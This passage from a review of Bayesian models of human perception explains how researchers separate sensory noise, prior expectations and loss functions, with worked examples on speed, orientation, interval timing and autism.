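Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that much of the variability researchers attribute to noise comes from inference based on wrong assumptions. They imagine a politician with a constant approval rating of 60% who gets weekly figures from two polling companies, one that interviews 900 people and one that interviews 100. If he knows the sample sizes, he gives the first figure nine times the weight of the second, and his estimate has an SD of about 1.5 percentage points. If he assumes the polls are the same size and takes a simple average, the SD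 is about 2.6 points. The polls are no noisier and his method involves no randomness, but his estimate varies more because he has misjudged the polls' reliability.

In a second example, Beck and colleagues simulated a detector that had to tell whether a slightly noisy striped patch was tilted 5 degrees left or right. A detector tuned to the wrong stripe width gave responses that varied 54 times as much as those of the ideal detector, so over 98% of its variability came from the mismatch. They also simulated a network that combined sight and sound. Adding neurons averaged out the random noise of individual cells but did not remove the variability that came from giving the less reliable sense too much weight.

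These theoretical arguments and simulations do not measure how well people know their own noise, but they change what we can conclude from √J. If the brain wastes information after the senses have delivered it, responses will be less precise, and anyone using the formula will attribute the loss to encoding.

Several experiments find variability that arises beyond the senses. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people judged the average orientation of several striped patches. They hypothesised that people take account of noise in early sensory encoding but not of the noise they add when they combine varied or conflicting information, and concluded that this blindness explains people's poor inference. Drugowitsch Lab (2016) identified inference itself as the main source of variability in behaviour,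 whereas earlier reports had focused on sensory noise or random choice of action. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, compared many Bayesian observer models and traced most of their participants' variability to noisy estimates of the prior and a noisy decision process.

If people are blind mainly to noise that arises when they combine information, the usual assumption is safer when they judge a single line or pause than when they average many items. But researchers rarely check it, even in simple tasks.

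### Combining thresholds with biases

In forced choice, researchers have no responses on a scale to compare, so they measure noise with a *discrimination threshold*, the difference between two stimuli at which people choose correctly on, say, 75% of trials. Once they know the noise, they can infer the prior from people's biases.

Moving patterns generally appear slower when they have low contrast, meaning little difference between their light and dark parts. On the Bayesian explanation, people expect slow movement, and low contrast makes their measurements noisier, so the prior pulls their estimates further down. The bias alone does not reveal the prior, because a steep prior with little noise can produce the same bias as a shallow prior with a lot of noise. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, separated the prior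 from the noise by also using the variability of people's choices.

Five people looked at a central cross while two patches of stripes, one on each side of it, drifted for one second. They then pressed a button to indicate which had moved faster. One patch, the reference, had a contrast of 7.5% or 50% and a speed between 0.5 and 12 degrees of visual angle per second. The other had one of seven contrasts between 5% and 80%, and its speed on each trial depended on earlier answers. Each person completed 80 trials for each of 72 combinations.

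The model assumes that the observer estimates each speed separately and picks the higher estimate. Three further assumptions make it tractable:

- The logarithm of the prior is roughly a straight line across the width of the likelihood.
- Measurements are Gaussian and correct on average.
- The noise level is one function of speed multiplied by another function of contrast, and it changes slowly with speed.

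Stocker and Simoncelli also took the perceived speed to be the mode of the posterior, which fixes the loss function in advance. Under these assumptions,

average perceived speed ≈ true speed + (slope of the log prior) × (noise variance)

The variance of the perceived speed is approximately the noise variance. As an invented example, suppose that on a logarithmic speed scale the noise SD is 0.2 at high contrast and 0.4 at low contrast, and the log prior has a slope of −2, so doubling a speed makes it a quarter as probable. Two patches of equal contrast have the same bias, so it cancels when an observer compares them, and the threshold depends only on noise. For the observer to be correct 75% of the time, the speeds must differ by about 21% for two high-contrast patches and 46% for two low-contrast ones. A researcher who measured those thresholds could work back to the noise SDs of 0.2 and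 0.4.

When the contrasts differ, the biases no longer cancel. They are −2 × 0.04 = −0.08 at high contrast and −2 × 0.16 = −0.32 at low contrast, so the low-contrast patch has to move 0.24 log units, or about 27%, faster to appear equally fast. Dividing the difference in bias, −0.24, by the difference in noise variance, 0.12, gives the slope of −2. Repeating this across speeds gives a series of slopes, and adding them up gives the prior. As Manning and colleagues point out, a forced-choice experiment therefore needs to compare stimuli that differ in reliability.

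Stocker and Simoncelli fitted all the trials together instead of calculating each slope by hand. For every participant, the recovered prior peaked at the slowest speed tested and fell as speed increased. It had much heavier tails than a Gaussian and roughly followed a power law over its central part. The noise was about constant on a logarithmic scale of speed and fell as contrast rose. The model had 18 free parameters and predicted choices almost as well as separate curves fitted to each of the 72 conditions, which needed 144 parameters. Earlier models with Gaussian priors did considerably worse.

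This good fit does not establish that contrast acts through noise, because lower contrast might instead make speeds appear slower directly. *But Still It Moves* proposes that people have learned an association between speed and contrast in natural images, and tests this by making speeds harder to judge without changing contrast. If people rely on a slow-speed prior, any loss of reliability should make movement appear slower, whereas this manipulation should have no effect if contrast itself matters. The paper concludes that static image statistics underlie how we see motion.

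Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026) tested the link between contrast and noise more directly in a conference poster, *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?* Participants compared a fixed reference speed with an adjustable comparison speed. If low contrast adds noise, a pair with one high-contrast and one low-contrast pattern should have the same threshold whichever pattern is adjustable, because noise from both patterns affects every decision. Instead, thresholds were larger when the comparison had low contrast, whatever the contrast of the reference. The poster suggests that contrast may change how steeply perceived speed rises with actual speed, rather than changing the noise.

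But a Bayesian observer whose noise depends on contrast can produce the same asymmetry if her prior strongly compresses her estimates. Take the distance observer with a prior SD of 4 metres and let her compare a clear target (noise SD 2, slope 0.8) with a dim one (noise SD 4, slope 0.5). The difference between her two estimates has an SD of 2.56 metres. To shift that difference by one SD, the researcher has to move the clear target by 2.56 / 0.8 = 3.2 metres or the dim one by 2.56 / 0.5 = 5.1 metres. The poster's result therefore counts against Stocker and Simoncelli's assumption that the prior shifts estimates without compressing them, and against the idea that only noise influences thresholds, but it doesn't rule out that contrast changes the noise.

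Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, found that at contrasts between 3% and 15%, lowering contrast reduced perceived speed less when patterns moved fast. Stocker and Simoncelli had seen the same weakening at their fastest speed. Stocker and Simoncelli acknowledged that even if fast, low-contrast patterns looked faster than high-contrast ones, their model could fit the data with a prior that rises at high speeds. Because this flexibility makes a good fit less convincing as evidence for the prior, they recommended using each person's recovered prior and noise to predict behaviour in a different task.

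Researchers later applied the method to orientation, where they could compare the prior with measurements of the environment. Five people saw two arrays of small striped patches and judged whether the average orientation of the right-hand array was clockwise or counter-clockwise of that of the left-hand array. All the patches in a low-noise array had the same orientation, while those in a high-noise array varied with an SD of about 22 degrees. Comparisons between two arrays of the same type gave the noise at each orientation, and comparisons between the two types gave the difference in bias.

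People discriminated low-noise arrays best near horizontal and vertical. High-noise arrays looked up to 12 degrees closer to horizontal or vertical than low-noise arrays with the same average orientation. A uniform prior predicted either no such bias or a small one in the wrong direction. The recovered priors peaked at horizontal and vertical, and their shape closely matched the distribution of local orientations in a large set of photographs.

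This match is the strongest evidence for the method, because the photographs were not used to fit the prior. But the analysis assumed that people know how unreliable each type of array is. Judging a high-noise array requires combining conflicting orientations, and Herce Castañón and colleagues believe people are unaware of their own noise when they do this. If participants underestimated this noise, a steeper prior would be needed to explain their biases, so their actual priors would have sharper peaks than the recovered ones.

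Hahn and colleagues analysed de Gardelle's reproduction data, treating the loss function as unknown too, and recovered a nearly uniform prior instead. That prior resembled the mix of orientations in the experiment, while the recovered precision resembled the mix in photographs. The loss function may explain part of the disagreement, because it affects which prior fits best.

In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, varying the stimulus noise helped to identify the model, but generally less than varying the sensory noise did. They also found that, for forced choice, three levels of sensory noise are enough when both stimuli are noisy, and two are enough when the noise in one stimulus is negligible. Preliminary simulations suggested that forced choice might need more trials than estimation.

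### Weak priors or sharper senses in autism

Separating sensory noise from the prior also matters in a dispute about autism. Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr proposed in *When the world becomes 'too real'* (2012) that autistic people have weaker priors, so expectations influence their perception less. Jon Brock replied that more precise senses would also reduce the influence of expectations. Both proposals can predict the same average responses, as the distance example shows. All four observers below have a prior mean of 10 metres and no motor noise.

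| | Prior SD | Actual noise SD | Believed noise SD | Slope | Responses to a 15 m target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison observer | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m | 0.5 | mean 12.5 m, SD 2 m |
| Weaker prior | 8 m | 4 m | 4 m | 0.8 | mean 14 m, SD 3.2 m |
| Sharper senses | 4 m | 2 m | 2 m | 0.8 | mean 14 m, SD 1.6 m |
| Underestimated noise | 4 m | 4 m | 2 m | 0.8 | mean 14 m, SD 3.2 m |

A weaker prior makes responses more variable than the comparison observer's, while sharper senses make them less variable. Researchers therefore need to measure variability as well as bias to tell the two accounts apart, and motor noise must be similar in both groups. Neither measure distinguishes a weaker prior from an observer's underestimate of their own sensory noise.

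Karvelis, Seitz and colleagues applied this reasoning in 2018 to people without an autism diagnosis, who completed a questionnaire on autistic traits. Participants judged the direction of moving dots, and some directions occurred more often than others. People with more autistic traits were less influenced by the frequent directions. In the fitted Bayesian model, this difference came from more precise sensory measurements, not weaker priors, which supports Brock's account.

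In 2021, Noel, Zhang and colleagues compared autistic and non-autistic people on an orientation estimation task and calculated sensory precision from their responses. Precision was lower overall in the autistic group. In both groups it was initially highest for the orientations that are common in natural scenes. After training with feedback on evenly distributed orientations, the non-autistic group's precision increased and shifted towards the new distribution, while the autistic group's did not change significantly.

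The two studies differ in their participants and their stimuli, so both could be right. Autistic traits in the general population may not have the same perceptual effects as diagnosed autism, and precision for motion may differ from precision for orientation. People with less steady hands or more lapses of attention will also give more variable estimates, and a researcher who doesn't model those sources separately will mistake the extra variability for poor encoding. Testing each group at several noise levels would help to separate motor noise from sensory noise. To find out whether autistic people have weaker priors or underestimate their sensory noise, researchers would also need to measure how confident participants are in their answers.

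## Recovering the prior when loss depends only on the size of the error

The order of two responses depends only on the measurements behind them, but the average response to a stimulus also depends on the observer's prior and loss function. Once researchers have found J from the order of responses, they can therefore use the bias to try to recover the prior. Hahn and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for observers with an Lp loss, where the loss is the size of the error raised to the power p, whatever the true stimulus. This restriction rules out the rescaling that made prior and loss inseparable, but a different trade-off between them remains.

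### How the loss function affects the bias

When sensory noise is small, the bias is approximately

bias ≈ (ln prior)′ / J + [(p + 2) / 4] × (1/J)′

The prime stands for the slope with respect to the stimulus. Because 1/J is the noise variance in stimulus units, (ln prior)′ / J is the slope of the log prior times the noise variance, as in Stocker and Simoncelli's model of speed. Researchers call this part of the bias *attraction* because it moves responses towards stimuli the observer expects, and the other part *repulsion* because it moves responses away from stimuli she encodes precisely. Hahn and colleagues state the formula for squared error, for which (p + 2)/4 equals 1. The factor for other losses follows from a short derivation.

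Suppose an observer encodes long pauses less precisely than short ones. After any measurement, the pauses that could have produced it stretch further above the most likely value than below it, so her posterior has a longer upper tail. We can write a narrow posterior like this as c + az + bz², where z is a standard Gaussian variable and b is much smaller than a. If her loss is |error|ᵖ, her best response is the point where the expected marginal losses from guessing too high and too low balance, which is approximately c + (p − 1)b. With absolute error (p = 1) this is c, the median. With squared error (p = 2) it is c + b, the mean. The mode is at c − 2b, which the formula gives when p = −1, although the loss that leads to the mode (an equal penalty for every miss) is usually written as p = 0. Hahn and colleagues also substitute −1 for 0 in this case.

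Because b is one quarter of (1/J)′, the best response lies (p + 1)/4 × (1/J)′ above the mode. The slope of the prior moves the mode itself by (ln prior)′ / J. The measurements add another quarter of (1/J)′. They scatter evenly on the observer's internal scale, but when we convert them back into milliseconds, those on the imprecise side spread further, which raises their average by b. The total coefficient of (1/J)′ is therefore (p + 2)/4.

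Under *Weber's law*, the noise SD is a fixed percentage of the stimulus. If that percentage is 10, the noise SD for a pause of 1,000 milliseconds is 100 milliseconds, so 1/J is 10,000, and it rises by 20 for each extra millisecond. An observer with this noise and a flat prior will overestimate the pause by about 20 milliseconds under squared error, 15 under absolute error, 5 when reporting the mode, and 50 if p is 8.

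If researchers know the loss function, they can work out the prior from the bias. Suppose responses to the 1,000-millisecond pause average 1,010 and the observer minimises squared error. Repulsion accounts for +20 milliseconds, so attraction accounts for −10, and the log prior has a slope of −10 / 10,000, or −0.001 per millisecond. Repeating this for other pauses and adding up the slopes gives the whole prior. Hahn and colleagues prove that this works for any known Lp loss and any smooth prior and encoding. The error in the recovered prior shrinks in proportion to the noise variance.

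In 2005 Liam Paninski published a nonparametric method for recovering the prior, which does not require it to be Gaussian or to belong to any other fixed family. The method takes the encoding and the loss function as given. With those fixed, the condition that a response has the lowest expected loss is a linear equation in the prior, so each response adds a constraint that does not depend on the others. Hahn and colleagues also recover the encoding from the same responses, but at a single noise level they too need to know the loss.

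### One noise level and an unknown loss

If the researcher does not know p, attraction and repulsion can offset each other. Suppose we change the exponent from p₁ to p₂. This changes the repulsion, and we can restore the original bias by giving the observer a different prior:

prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

The formula follows from setting the two biases equal, because J × (1/J)′ is the slope of −ln J. To this order of approximation, the two observers give the same response to every measurement, so their responses have the same distribution, not just the same average.

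Suppose an observer has a flat prior and minimises squared error. J is four times as high for vertical lines as for oblique ones, so she can detect a change half as large when the line is vertical. Researchers who assume different losses will recover different priors from her responses.

| Loss the researcher assumes | Recovered density at vertical ÷ density at oblique |
|---|---|
| Equal penalty for every miss (mode) | 0.35 |
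| Absolute error (p = 1) | 0.71 |
| Squared error (p = 2) | 1 |
| p = 4 | 2 |
| p = 8 | 8 |

One researcher would conclude that the observer expects oblique lines nearly three times as often as vertical ones, while another would conclude that she expects vertical lines eight times as often as oblique ones. Hahn and colleagues simulated 10,000 responses from an observer with squared error and fitted models with several exponents. The fitted models all recovered the encoding but distorted the prior as the trade-off formula predicts. They also predicted new responses about equally well, so the quality of fit did not show which prior was right.

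If J is the same for every stimulus, J^((p₂ − p₁)/4) is a constant and the prior does not change. The researcher can then recover the prior without knowing the loss, but may not be able to recover the loss. In the distance example from the start, the prior and the noise were Gaussian and the noise was the same at every distance, so the posterior was symmetrical and its mean, median and mode coincided. After a measurement of 16 metres, 14.8 metres is the best response under every Lp loss. The observer's exponent makes no difference to her behaviour, so the researcher cannot identify it, however dim the light.

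The trade-off matters most for quantities that people encode unevenly, such as probabilities. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments in which 86 people judged what percentage of the dots in an array had a certain colour. People tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. The researchers attribute this to encoding that is precise near 0% and 100% and imprecise in between, which pushes estimates away from both ends. For example, an observer who encodes log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) with a noise SD of 0.4, has a flat prior and minimises squared error reports 10% as about 12% and 90% as about 88%.

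The formula for J uses only the order of responses, so the conclusion about precision does not depend on assuming squared error, but the recovered prior does. For log-odds encoding, J^(−1/4) is proportional to the square root of P(1 − P), where P is the percentage written as a fraction. An observer who minimises absolute error and whose prior has this shape, so that she expects 50% about 1.7 times as often as 10%, would therefore respond in the same way as one who minimises squared error and has a flat prior. With data from one noise level, a researcher who assumed squared error would conclude that the first observer's prior was flat when it was humped.

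Assuming a link between the prior and the encoding would remove the ambiguity. Under *efficient coding*, the idea that the brain devotes most precision to common stimuli, √J is often taken to be proportional to the prior. The slope of the log prior is then half the slope of ln J, and the bias simplifies to p/4 × (1/J)′. The loss could be identified from the ratio of the bias to (1/J)′, which would be 0.5 for squared error, 0.25 for absolute error and −0.25 for the mode. Whatever the loss, the bias would be proportional to the slope of the squared discrimination threshold.

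But this proportionality does not require √J to match the prior. Morais and Pillow, in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, showed that the same law holds more generally when J is proportional to the prior raised to a power α. The ratio is then (p + 2)/4 − 1/α. A ratio of 0.5 could come from squared error with α = 2 or from absolute error with α = 4, so a researcher would also have to know α to infer the loss function. In an experiment, the encoding may not follow the prior at all, because people can learn a new distribution of stimuli without changing how they encode them. Tong and colleagues recovered the prior and the encoding separately and found that they did not always match.

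### Why more noise levels help

Varying the noise, as with the two throwers, can separate two observers whose biases match at one noise level, but only through terms that the approximate bias formula omits. Both parts of the formula contain 1/J, so if the noise variance quadruples, attraction and repulsion both quadruple, and the formula gives the two observers matching biases at every noise level. The omitted terms are proportional to the square of the noise variance.

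Suppose a researcher measures an average bias of 0.75 degrees for lines at a certain angle. With a shorter exposure, the order of the responses shows that the noise variance has quadrupled, and the bias is now 2.4 degrees instead of 3. If we write the bias as A times the noise variance plus B times its square, and measure the variance in units of its lower value, we have two equations:

A + B = 0.75
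4A + 16B = 2.4

The solution is A = 0.8 and B = −0.05. Any exponent can produce an A of 0.8 with a suitable prior. But once the researcher has chosen a prior for each exponent to fit A at every angle, nothing is left to adjust, so each pair of exponent and prior predicts specific values of B. For most observers, only the true pair predicts all of them correctly. With a single noise level, the researcher could measure only the sum, A + B = 0.75, and could usually fit it under any exponent by slightly changing the prior.

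Hahn and colleagues proved that two noise levels are usually enough to recover the encoding, the prior and the exponent together. Both noise levels have to be small, but the researcher does not need to know their size. Wei and Hahn (2024) had announced the main results in a conference poster, *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*.

In practice B is hard to measure. When the noise SD halves, the scatter of the responses also halves, but the bias falls to a quarter and the B term to a sixteenth. The scatter is then eight times larger relative to the B term, so measuring that term with the same relative precision takes 64 times as many trials, compared with four times as many for the bias. An experiment with very little noise can therefore reveal the prior under a known loss but reveals very little about the loss, while one with a lot of noise blurs the details of the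 prior. We therefore expect a mixture of low and high noise to work best, and simulations by Hahn and colleagues support this.

They simulated four observers, combining a flat or uneven prior with flat or uneven encoding, and gave each exponents of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They varied the number of trials from 2,000 to 40,000 and the number of noise levels from one to four, and compared how well models with the right and wrong exponents predicted responses they had not been fitted to. With one noise level, different exponents usually predicted the responses almost equally well, though a single intermediate level was sometimes enough to identify the exponent, particularly when it was small. Two levels helped, especially when one was high and the other low. With four levels, the best-fitting exponent was generally the true one or close to it. Going from one noise level to four could help more than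 doubling the number of trials.

In another test, Hahn and colleagues drew smooth priors and encodings at random and simulated 10,000 responses from each observer at four noise levels taken from a real experiment. The fitted models consistently recovered all three parts. The realistic noise levels matter because the proofs assume small noise but do not specify how small. Hahn and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate their planned experiment to find out whether its noise is small enough.

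### Exceptions of volume zero

The proof for two noise levels covers every model outside an exceptional set of "volume zero". Hahn and colleagues define volume by drawing the prior and the encoding independently as random smooth curves. In the exceptional models, the two curves jointly satisfy a certain differential equation, and the probability of drawing such a pair is zero.

But researchers do not choose models at random. They prefer models that are easy to solve, and simple formulas tend to satisfy special equations. The brain's prior and encoding may also be related. If efficient coding determines the encoding from the prior, a proof that treats the two as independent does not settle whether such models are identifiable.

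One exception is common. Many researchers who study durations, distances and weights assume Weber's law and a lognormal prior. On a logarithmic scale both the noise and the prior are Gaussian, so the posterior is too, with some mean M and variance V. The best response under an Lp loss is then

r = exp[M + ((p − 1)/2) × V]

Unlike the general bias formula, this one is exact. It gives the median of a lognormal distribution for p = 1, the mean for p = 2 and the mode for p = −1. To check it for other values of p, let y be the logarithm of s/r, which is positive when the true pause is longer than the response. The response is best when the expected marginal losses from guessing too low and too high are equal. The marginal loss from an error is proportional to |s − r|^(p − 1), which is an even function of y multiplied by e^((p − 1)y/2). The exponential factor exactly offsets y's mean of −(p − 1)V/2,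 so positive and negative values of y balance.

M is a weighted average of the log measurement and the log of the prior median. If the measurement has a weight of w, the prior has a weight of 1 − w, and V equals (1 − w) times the variance of the log prior. The loss therefore adds

((p − 1)/2) × (1 − w) × prior log-variance

to the log response. Moving the log of the prior median up by ((p − 1)/2) times the prior log-variance would add exactly the same amount. Extra noise increases 1 − w, which magnifies the effects of the loss and the prior equally, so the two remain indistinguishable at every noise level.

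One observer minimises squared error and has a prior with a median of 800 milliseconds and a log-scale SD of 0.2. All the observers below have the same prior SD and respond to each measurement as this one does.

| Loss | Prior median | Response to a measurement of 1,000 ms, noise log-SD 0.1 | The same, noise log-SD 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalty for every miss (mode) | 849 ms | 960 ms | 903 ms |
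| Absolute error | 816 ms | 960 ms | 903 ms |
| Squared error | 800 ms | 960 ms | 903 ms |
| p = 4 | 769 ms | 960 ms | 903 ms |
| p = 8 | 710 ms | 960 ms | 903 ms |

Without knowing the loss, the researcher can still recover the width of the prior, and its median lies between 710 and 849 milliseconds if these are the only plausible losses. A study of whether people expect longer pauses after hearing long ones would be unaffected, because a fixed loss shifts the recovered median by the same proportion before and after, as long as the width of the prior stays the same. But comparing the prior median with the average pause in the experiment would be unsafe, because a gap of 2% could mean either that people learned the average slightly wrong or that they minimise absolute error.

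Hahn and colleagues looked for this exception in data from Remington and colleagues. People saw a flash at the end of an interval and reproduced the interval by pressing a key. The intervals came from a limited range, and the experiment had one noise level. Responses were biased towards the middle of the range and varied more for longer intervals. A model with Weber's law and a prior resembling a lognormal fitted these responses well, but it fitted equally well under every exponent. When Hahn and colleagues simulated the same experiment with four noise levels, the exponent was still unidentifiable.

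Straub and colleagues found in simulations that a second noise level helps with this type of model. But they considered only squared error with an added cost of effort, so the exponent was fixed in their fits.

### Teaching people a different prior

Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the observer's prior to move her out of the exceptional set. If people adapt to a new distribution of stimuli, almost any new prior will make the loss identifiable, whether or not their encoding also changes. They simulated an observer who followed Weber's law, had learned a prior with two peaks and reported the posterior mode. The fits identified her loss and recovered her prior with four noise levels, but could not with one.

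A prior with two peaks helps distinguish loss functions because it can leave the observer with a posterior that is far from Gaussian. Suppose she has learned that pauses last either about 600 or about 1,000 milliseconds, and a noisy measurement leaves her with odds of three to one in favour of 600. If the peaks are narrow, she reports about 600 milliseconds under absolute error and 700 under squared error. With p = 8, which penalises large errors much more heavily, she reports 784. Shifting the whole prior towards longer or shorter pauses cannot hide these differences, because it would also change the responses on trials when the measurement points clearly to 600, where all three observers report 600. The noise has to be high enough to leave her in doubt on other trials.

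When Hahn and colleagues proposed this experiment, nobody had yet run it with time intervals. It would work only if people learned the new prior and kept the same loss function, and the researcher controls neither. Acerbi and colleagues found that their participants had trouble learning a distribution of durations with two peaks, and if the two peaks merge into one broad hump in the prior people learn, the posterior may stay close to lognormal. But Tong and colleagues reported that 26 people who judged percentages did adapt to a two-peaked distribution, while their precision kept its U shape. If the loss function changed along with the prior, the researcher would be comparing two observers who differ in both.

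### A high exponent for orientation

The orientation experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues is not one of the exceptional cases, so Hahn and colleagues used its five exposure times to test whether extra noise levels help with real participants. When they fitted 2,000 trials from one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. With 2,000 trials from two exposure times combined, the difference could exceed 20.

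Two exposures helped only if they gave people substantially different amounts of information. The total information rose most between 80 and 160 milliseconds, and then only slightly up to 1,000 milliseconds. Exposures of 160 and 1,000 milliseconds would therefore give a researcher nearly the same noise level, even though one is about six times as long as the other. Checking J in each condition is better than relying on how different the conditions look.

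High exponents, such as 8, fit all 9,936 trials together clearly better than squared error did. The nearly flat prior mentioned earlier came from this analysis. If these participants' J had been four times as high at vertical as at oblique angles, a researcher assuming squared error would have concluded that they expected vertical lines one eighth as often as oblique ones.

An exponent of 8 is odd as a description of what people care about. It means that an error of 10 degrees is 256 times as bad as an error of 5 degrees. No participant had an obvious reason to feel this way, so it is worth asking what else could produce the same biases. One candidate is that people misjudge their own noise. Suppose the observer believes that her noise variance is k times its actual value. The prior and the loss then act on a posterior that is k times too wide in variance, while the average error of the measurements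 themselves stays the same. To a first approximation, the bias becomes

k × (ln prior)′ / J + [(1 + k(p + 1)) / 4] × (1/J)′

A researcher who assumes that the observer knows her own noise will attribute this bias to a loss exponent of k(p + 1) − 1 and a prior raised to the power k. If the observer has a flat prior and squared-error loss but believes her noise variance is three times its true value, the researcher will infer an exponent of 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 and a flat prior.

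This calculation uses only the leading terms of the bias. Hahn and colleagues fitted the whole distribution of responses at five exposures, which may contain enough information to tell the two explanations apart, but their model does not allow for misjudged noise, so their fits do not distinguish them. Misjudged noise could explain a high exponent only if people overestimated their noise. Herce Castañón and colleagues argue that people are blind to some of their noise, and an observer who underestimates her noise would appear to have a lower exponent than she really has. With squared error and k = ⅓, the apparent exponent would be 0. A high exponent therefore means that people's losses are unusually steep, that they overestimate their noise when judging a single patch, or that the model omits another source of bias.

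### When the results apply

Hahn and colleagues assume that the stimulus varies along one dimension, such as an angle, a length or a duration. They expect the theory to extend to several dimensions but have not shown that it does. The theory does not cover inferences about discrete categories, such as the meaning of a word. They also assume that the prior and the encoding are smooth and that the prior is never zero. The last assumption may fail when people have learned that every pause in a block lasts between 450 and 825 milliseconds and so rule out anything longer.

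Hard limits on the range also change the bias. Percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, so an observer who is unsure about a value near 0 will mostly err upwards. Tong and colleagues extended the bias formula to such scales by adding a third term, which moves responses away from the nearest limit. This term is proportional to the noise SD, whereas attraction and repulsion are proportional to its square, so it can dominate near the limits even when noise is low. It fades where the noise is small compared with the distance to the limit on the internal scale. A researcher who used the simpler formula close to a limit would mistake the effect of this term for that of a steep prior.

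When noise is small, almost any smooth, symmetric loss behaves like an Lp loss, so assuming an Lp loss is less restrictive than it seems. Simulations suggest that the method also tolerates the more flexible losses that Acerbi and colleagues used in their tests. It does not cover asymmetric losses, such as a higher penalty for arriving late than for arriving early.

Losses that depend on the true stimulus are not covered either, and for these, testing at extra noise levels can give false reassurance. The observer who minimised her squared percentage error and expected distances of about 10 metres behaves, at every noise level, exactly like one who minimises squared error in metres and expects about 7.3 metres. If a researcher analysed her responses at enough noise levels to identify the exponent, the fit would correctly return p = 2 but would put the prior median at 7.3 metres instead of 10.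 The same problem could affect the durations in the table, since people may well judge errors in time as percentages.

The proofs also require every noise level to share one encoding function, so that changing the noise rescales the whole precision curve. The five exposures in the orientation experiment met this condition fairly well. Varying contrast is riskier because it might change the curve's shape, although simulations by Hahn and colleagues suggest that the parts may remain identifiable even then.

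Finally, the method assumes that the observer is Bayesian. If she is not, it will still return a best-fitting prior, encoding and exponent, but these will not correspond to anything in her. Hahn and colleagues recommend simulating responses from the fitted model and checking that they reproduce the biases and scatter in the real data. This test can expose a bad model, but a model fitted to an observer who misjudges her noise, or who weighs errors differently for different stimuli, could still pass.

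## Identifiable in principle but not from the data at hand

With unlimited data, two noise levels are usually enough to identify an observer, but real experiments have only a few hundred or a few thousand trials. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, call a model *sloppy* if its parameters are identifiable but a change in one can nearly cancel a change in another.

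Suppose two people reproduce pauses from a short range (494 to 847 milliseconds) and a long range (847 to 1,200 milliseconds). All the standard deviations below are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.10 is about 10%.

| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior SD, short and long range | 0.16, 0.10 | 0.128, 0.08 |
| Sensory noise | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Motor noise | 0.07 | 0.082 |
| Slope, short and long range | 0.72, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.50 |
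| Response SD, short range | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Response SD, long range | 0.086 | 0.091 |

If their prior medians are the same, only the scatter in the long range distinguishes them, and it differs by 6%. An SD estimated from 500 trials is typically off by about 3%, so the researcher could easily confuse the two.

With plenty of data, one pair of values for sensory and motor noise would fit the responses clearly best. With 500 trials per range, many pairs fit almost equally well, with motor noise higher where sensory noise is lower. Each of these pairs also has its own prior, which is narrower when sensory noise is lower.

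### Which observers an experiment could confuse

Acerbi and colleagues devised a way to find such ridges before running an experiment. It needs a family of observers that is wide enough to include the plausible rivals and simple enough for a computer to work through hundreds of thousands of them. They built each observer in four stages:

- The observer encodes a stimulus s on an internal scale proportional to ln[1 + (s/s₀)ᵈ]. The scale is logarithmic when s is much larger than s₀, which gives Weber's law. When s is much smaller and d is 1, it is nearly linear. The noise is a mixture of two Gaussians, so it can be lopsided or have heavy tails.
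- Her prior is a sum of 15 evenly spaced Gaussians on that scale. Changing their weights can produce almost any smooth shape.
- Her loss is a mixture of two Gaussians turned upside down, so the penalty stops growing once an error is large enough.
- Her response includes motor noise, which has a constant part and a part that grows with the response. On a small share of trials she lapses and gives a random answer drawn from her prior.

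The width of the loss function matters most. Suppose the stimuli run from −1 to 1 on the internal scale and the loss is a single inverted Gaussian. If its width is 0.5, the loss for an error of 0.5 is about 20 times the loss for an error of 0.1, close to the ratio of 25 under squared error. If the width is 0.1, the ratio is only 2.5, and the best response is close to the mode of the posterior. Using Gaussians throughout gives a formula for the expected loss, so a computer can find the best response quickly.

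The researcher then chooses a *reference observer*, a plausible participant whose prior, sensory noise and loss function are all known, and measures how well each rival observer would explain the reference observer's responses. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average amount, over those responses, by which the log probability of a response is higher under the reference observer than under the rival. Multiplying it by the number of trials gives the amount by which the rival's log-likelihood is expected to fall below the reference observer's.

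The first observer in the table is the reference. The second has the same expected log likelihood in the short range, but in the long range hers is lower by about 0.0036 per trial, or 1.8 over 500 trials. Her relative support is therefore e^(−1.8), or about one sixth, which is too high to rule her out. With 5,000 trials per range the difference would be 18 and her support negligible. Acerbi and colleagues sampled observers in proportion to this support. The spread of the sample shows what the experiment would leave undetermined. Because the measure averages over all possible data sets, there is no need to simulate and fit them one by one.

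For interval timing, the reference observer had the average noise measured in an earlier experiment with human participants (0.10 and 0.07, as in the table). Her priors were smoothed versions of the two ranges. Four designs were compared by how closely the recovered priors matched the true ones. Each percentage is the probability that a design had the smallest error.

| Design | Short range | Long range |
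|---|---|---|
| Both ranges, 500 trials each | 6% | 7% |
| One range, 1,000 trials | 13% | 26% |
| Both ranges, observer adopts a narrow loss | 2% | 6% |
| Both ranges, motor noise measured separately | 79% | 61% |

In the basic design, the recovered priors had roughly the right mean but were considerably too narrow, because the fits could trade sensory noise against motor noise with little change in likelihood. Doubling the trials in one range helped only slightly. Measuring motor noise in a separate experiment removed most of the ambiguity, since it fixed one of the two parameters in the trade-off.

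The poor result for the narrow loss is harder to predict. The responses constrained the width of the loss only weakly, and errors in the width distorted the prior. Researchers sometimes try to control the loss through feedback, but rewarding only near misses does not necessarily make the observer's prior and loss easier to infer. Acerbi and colleagues therefore advise caution about claims, based on timing data alone, that people use a particular loss function.

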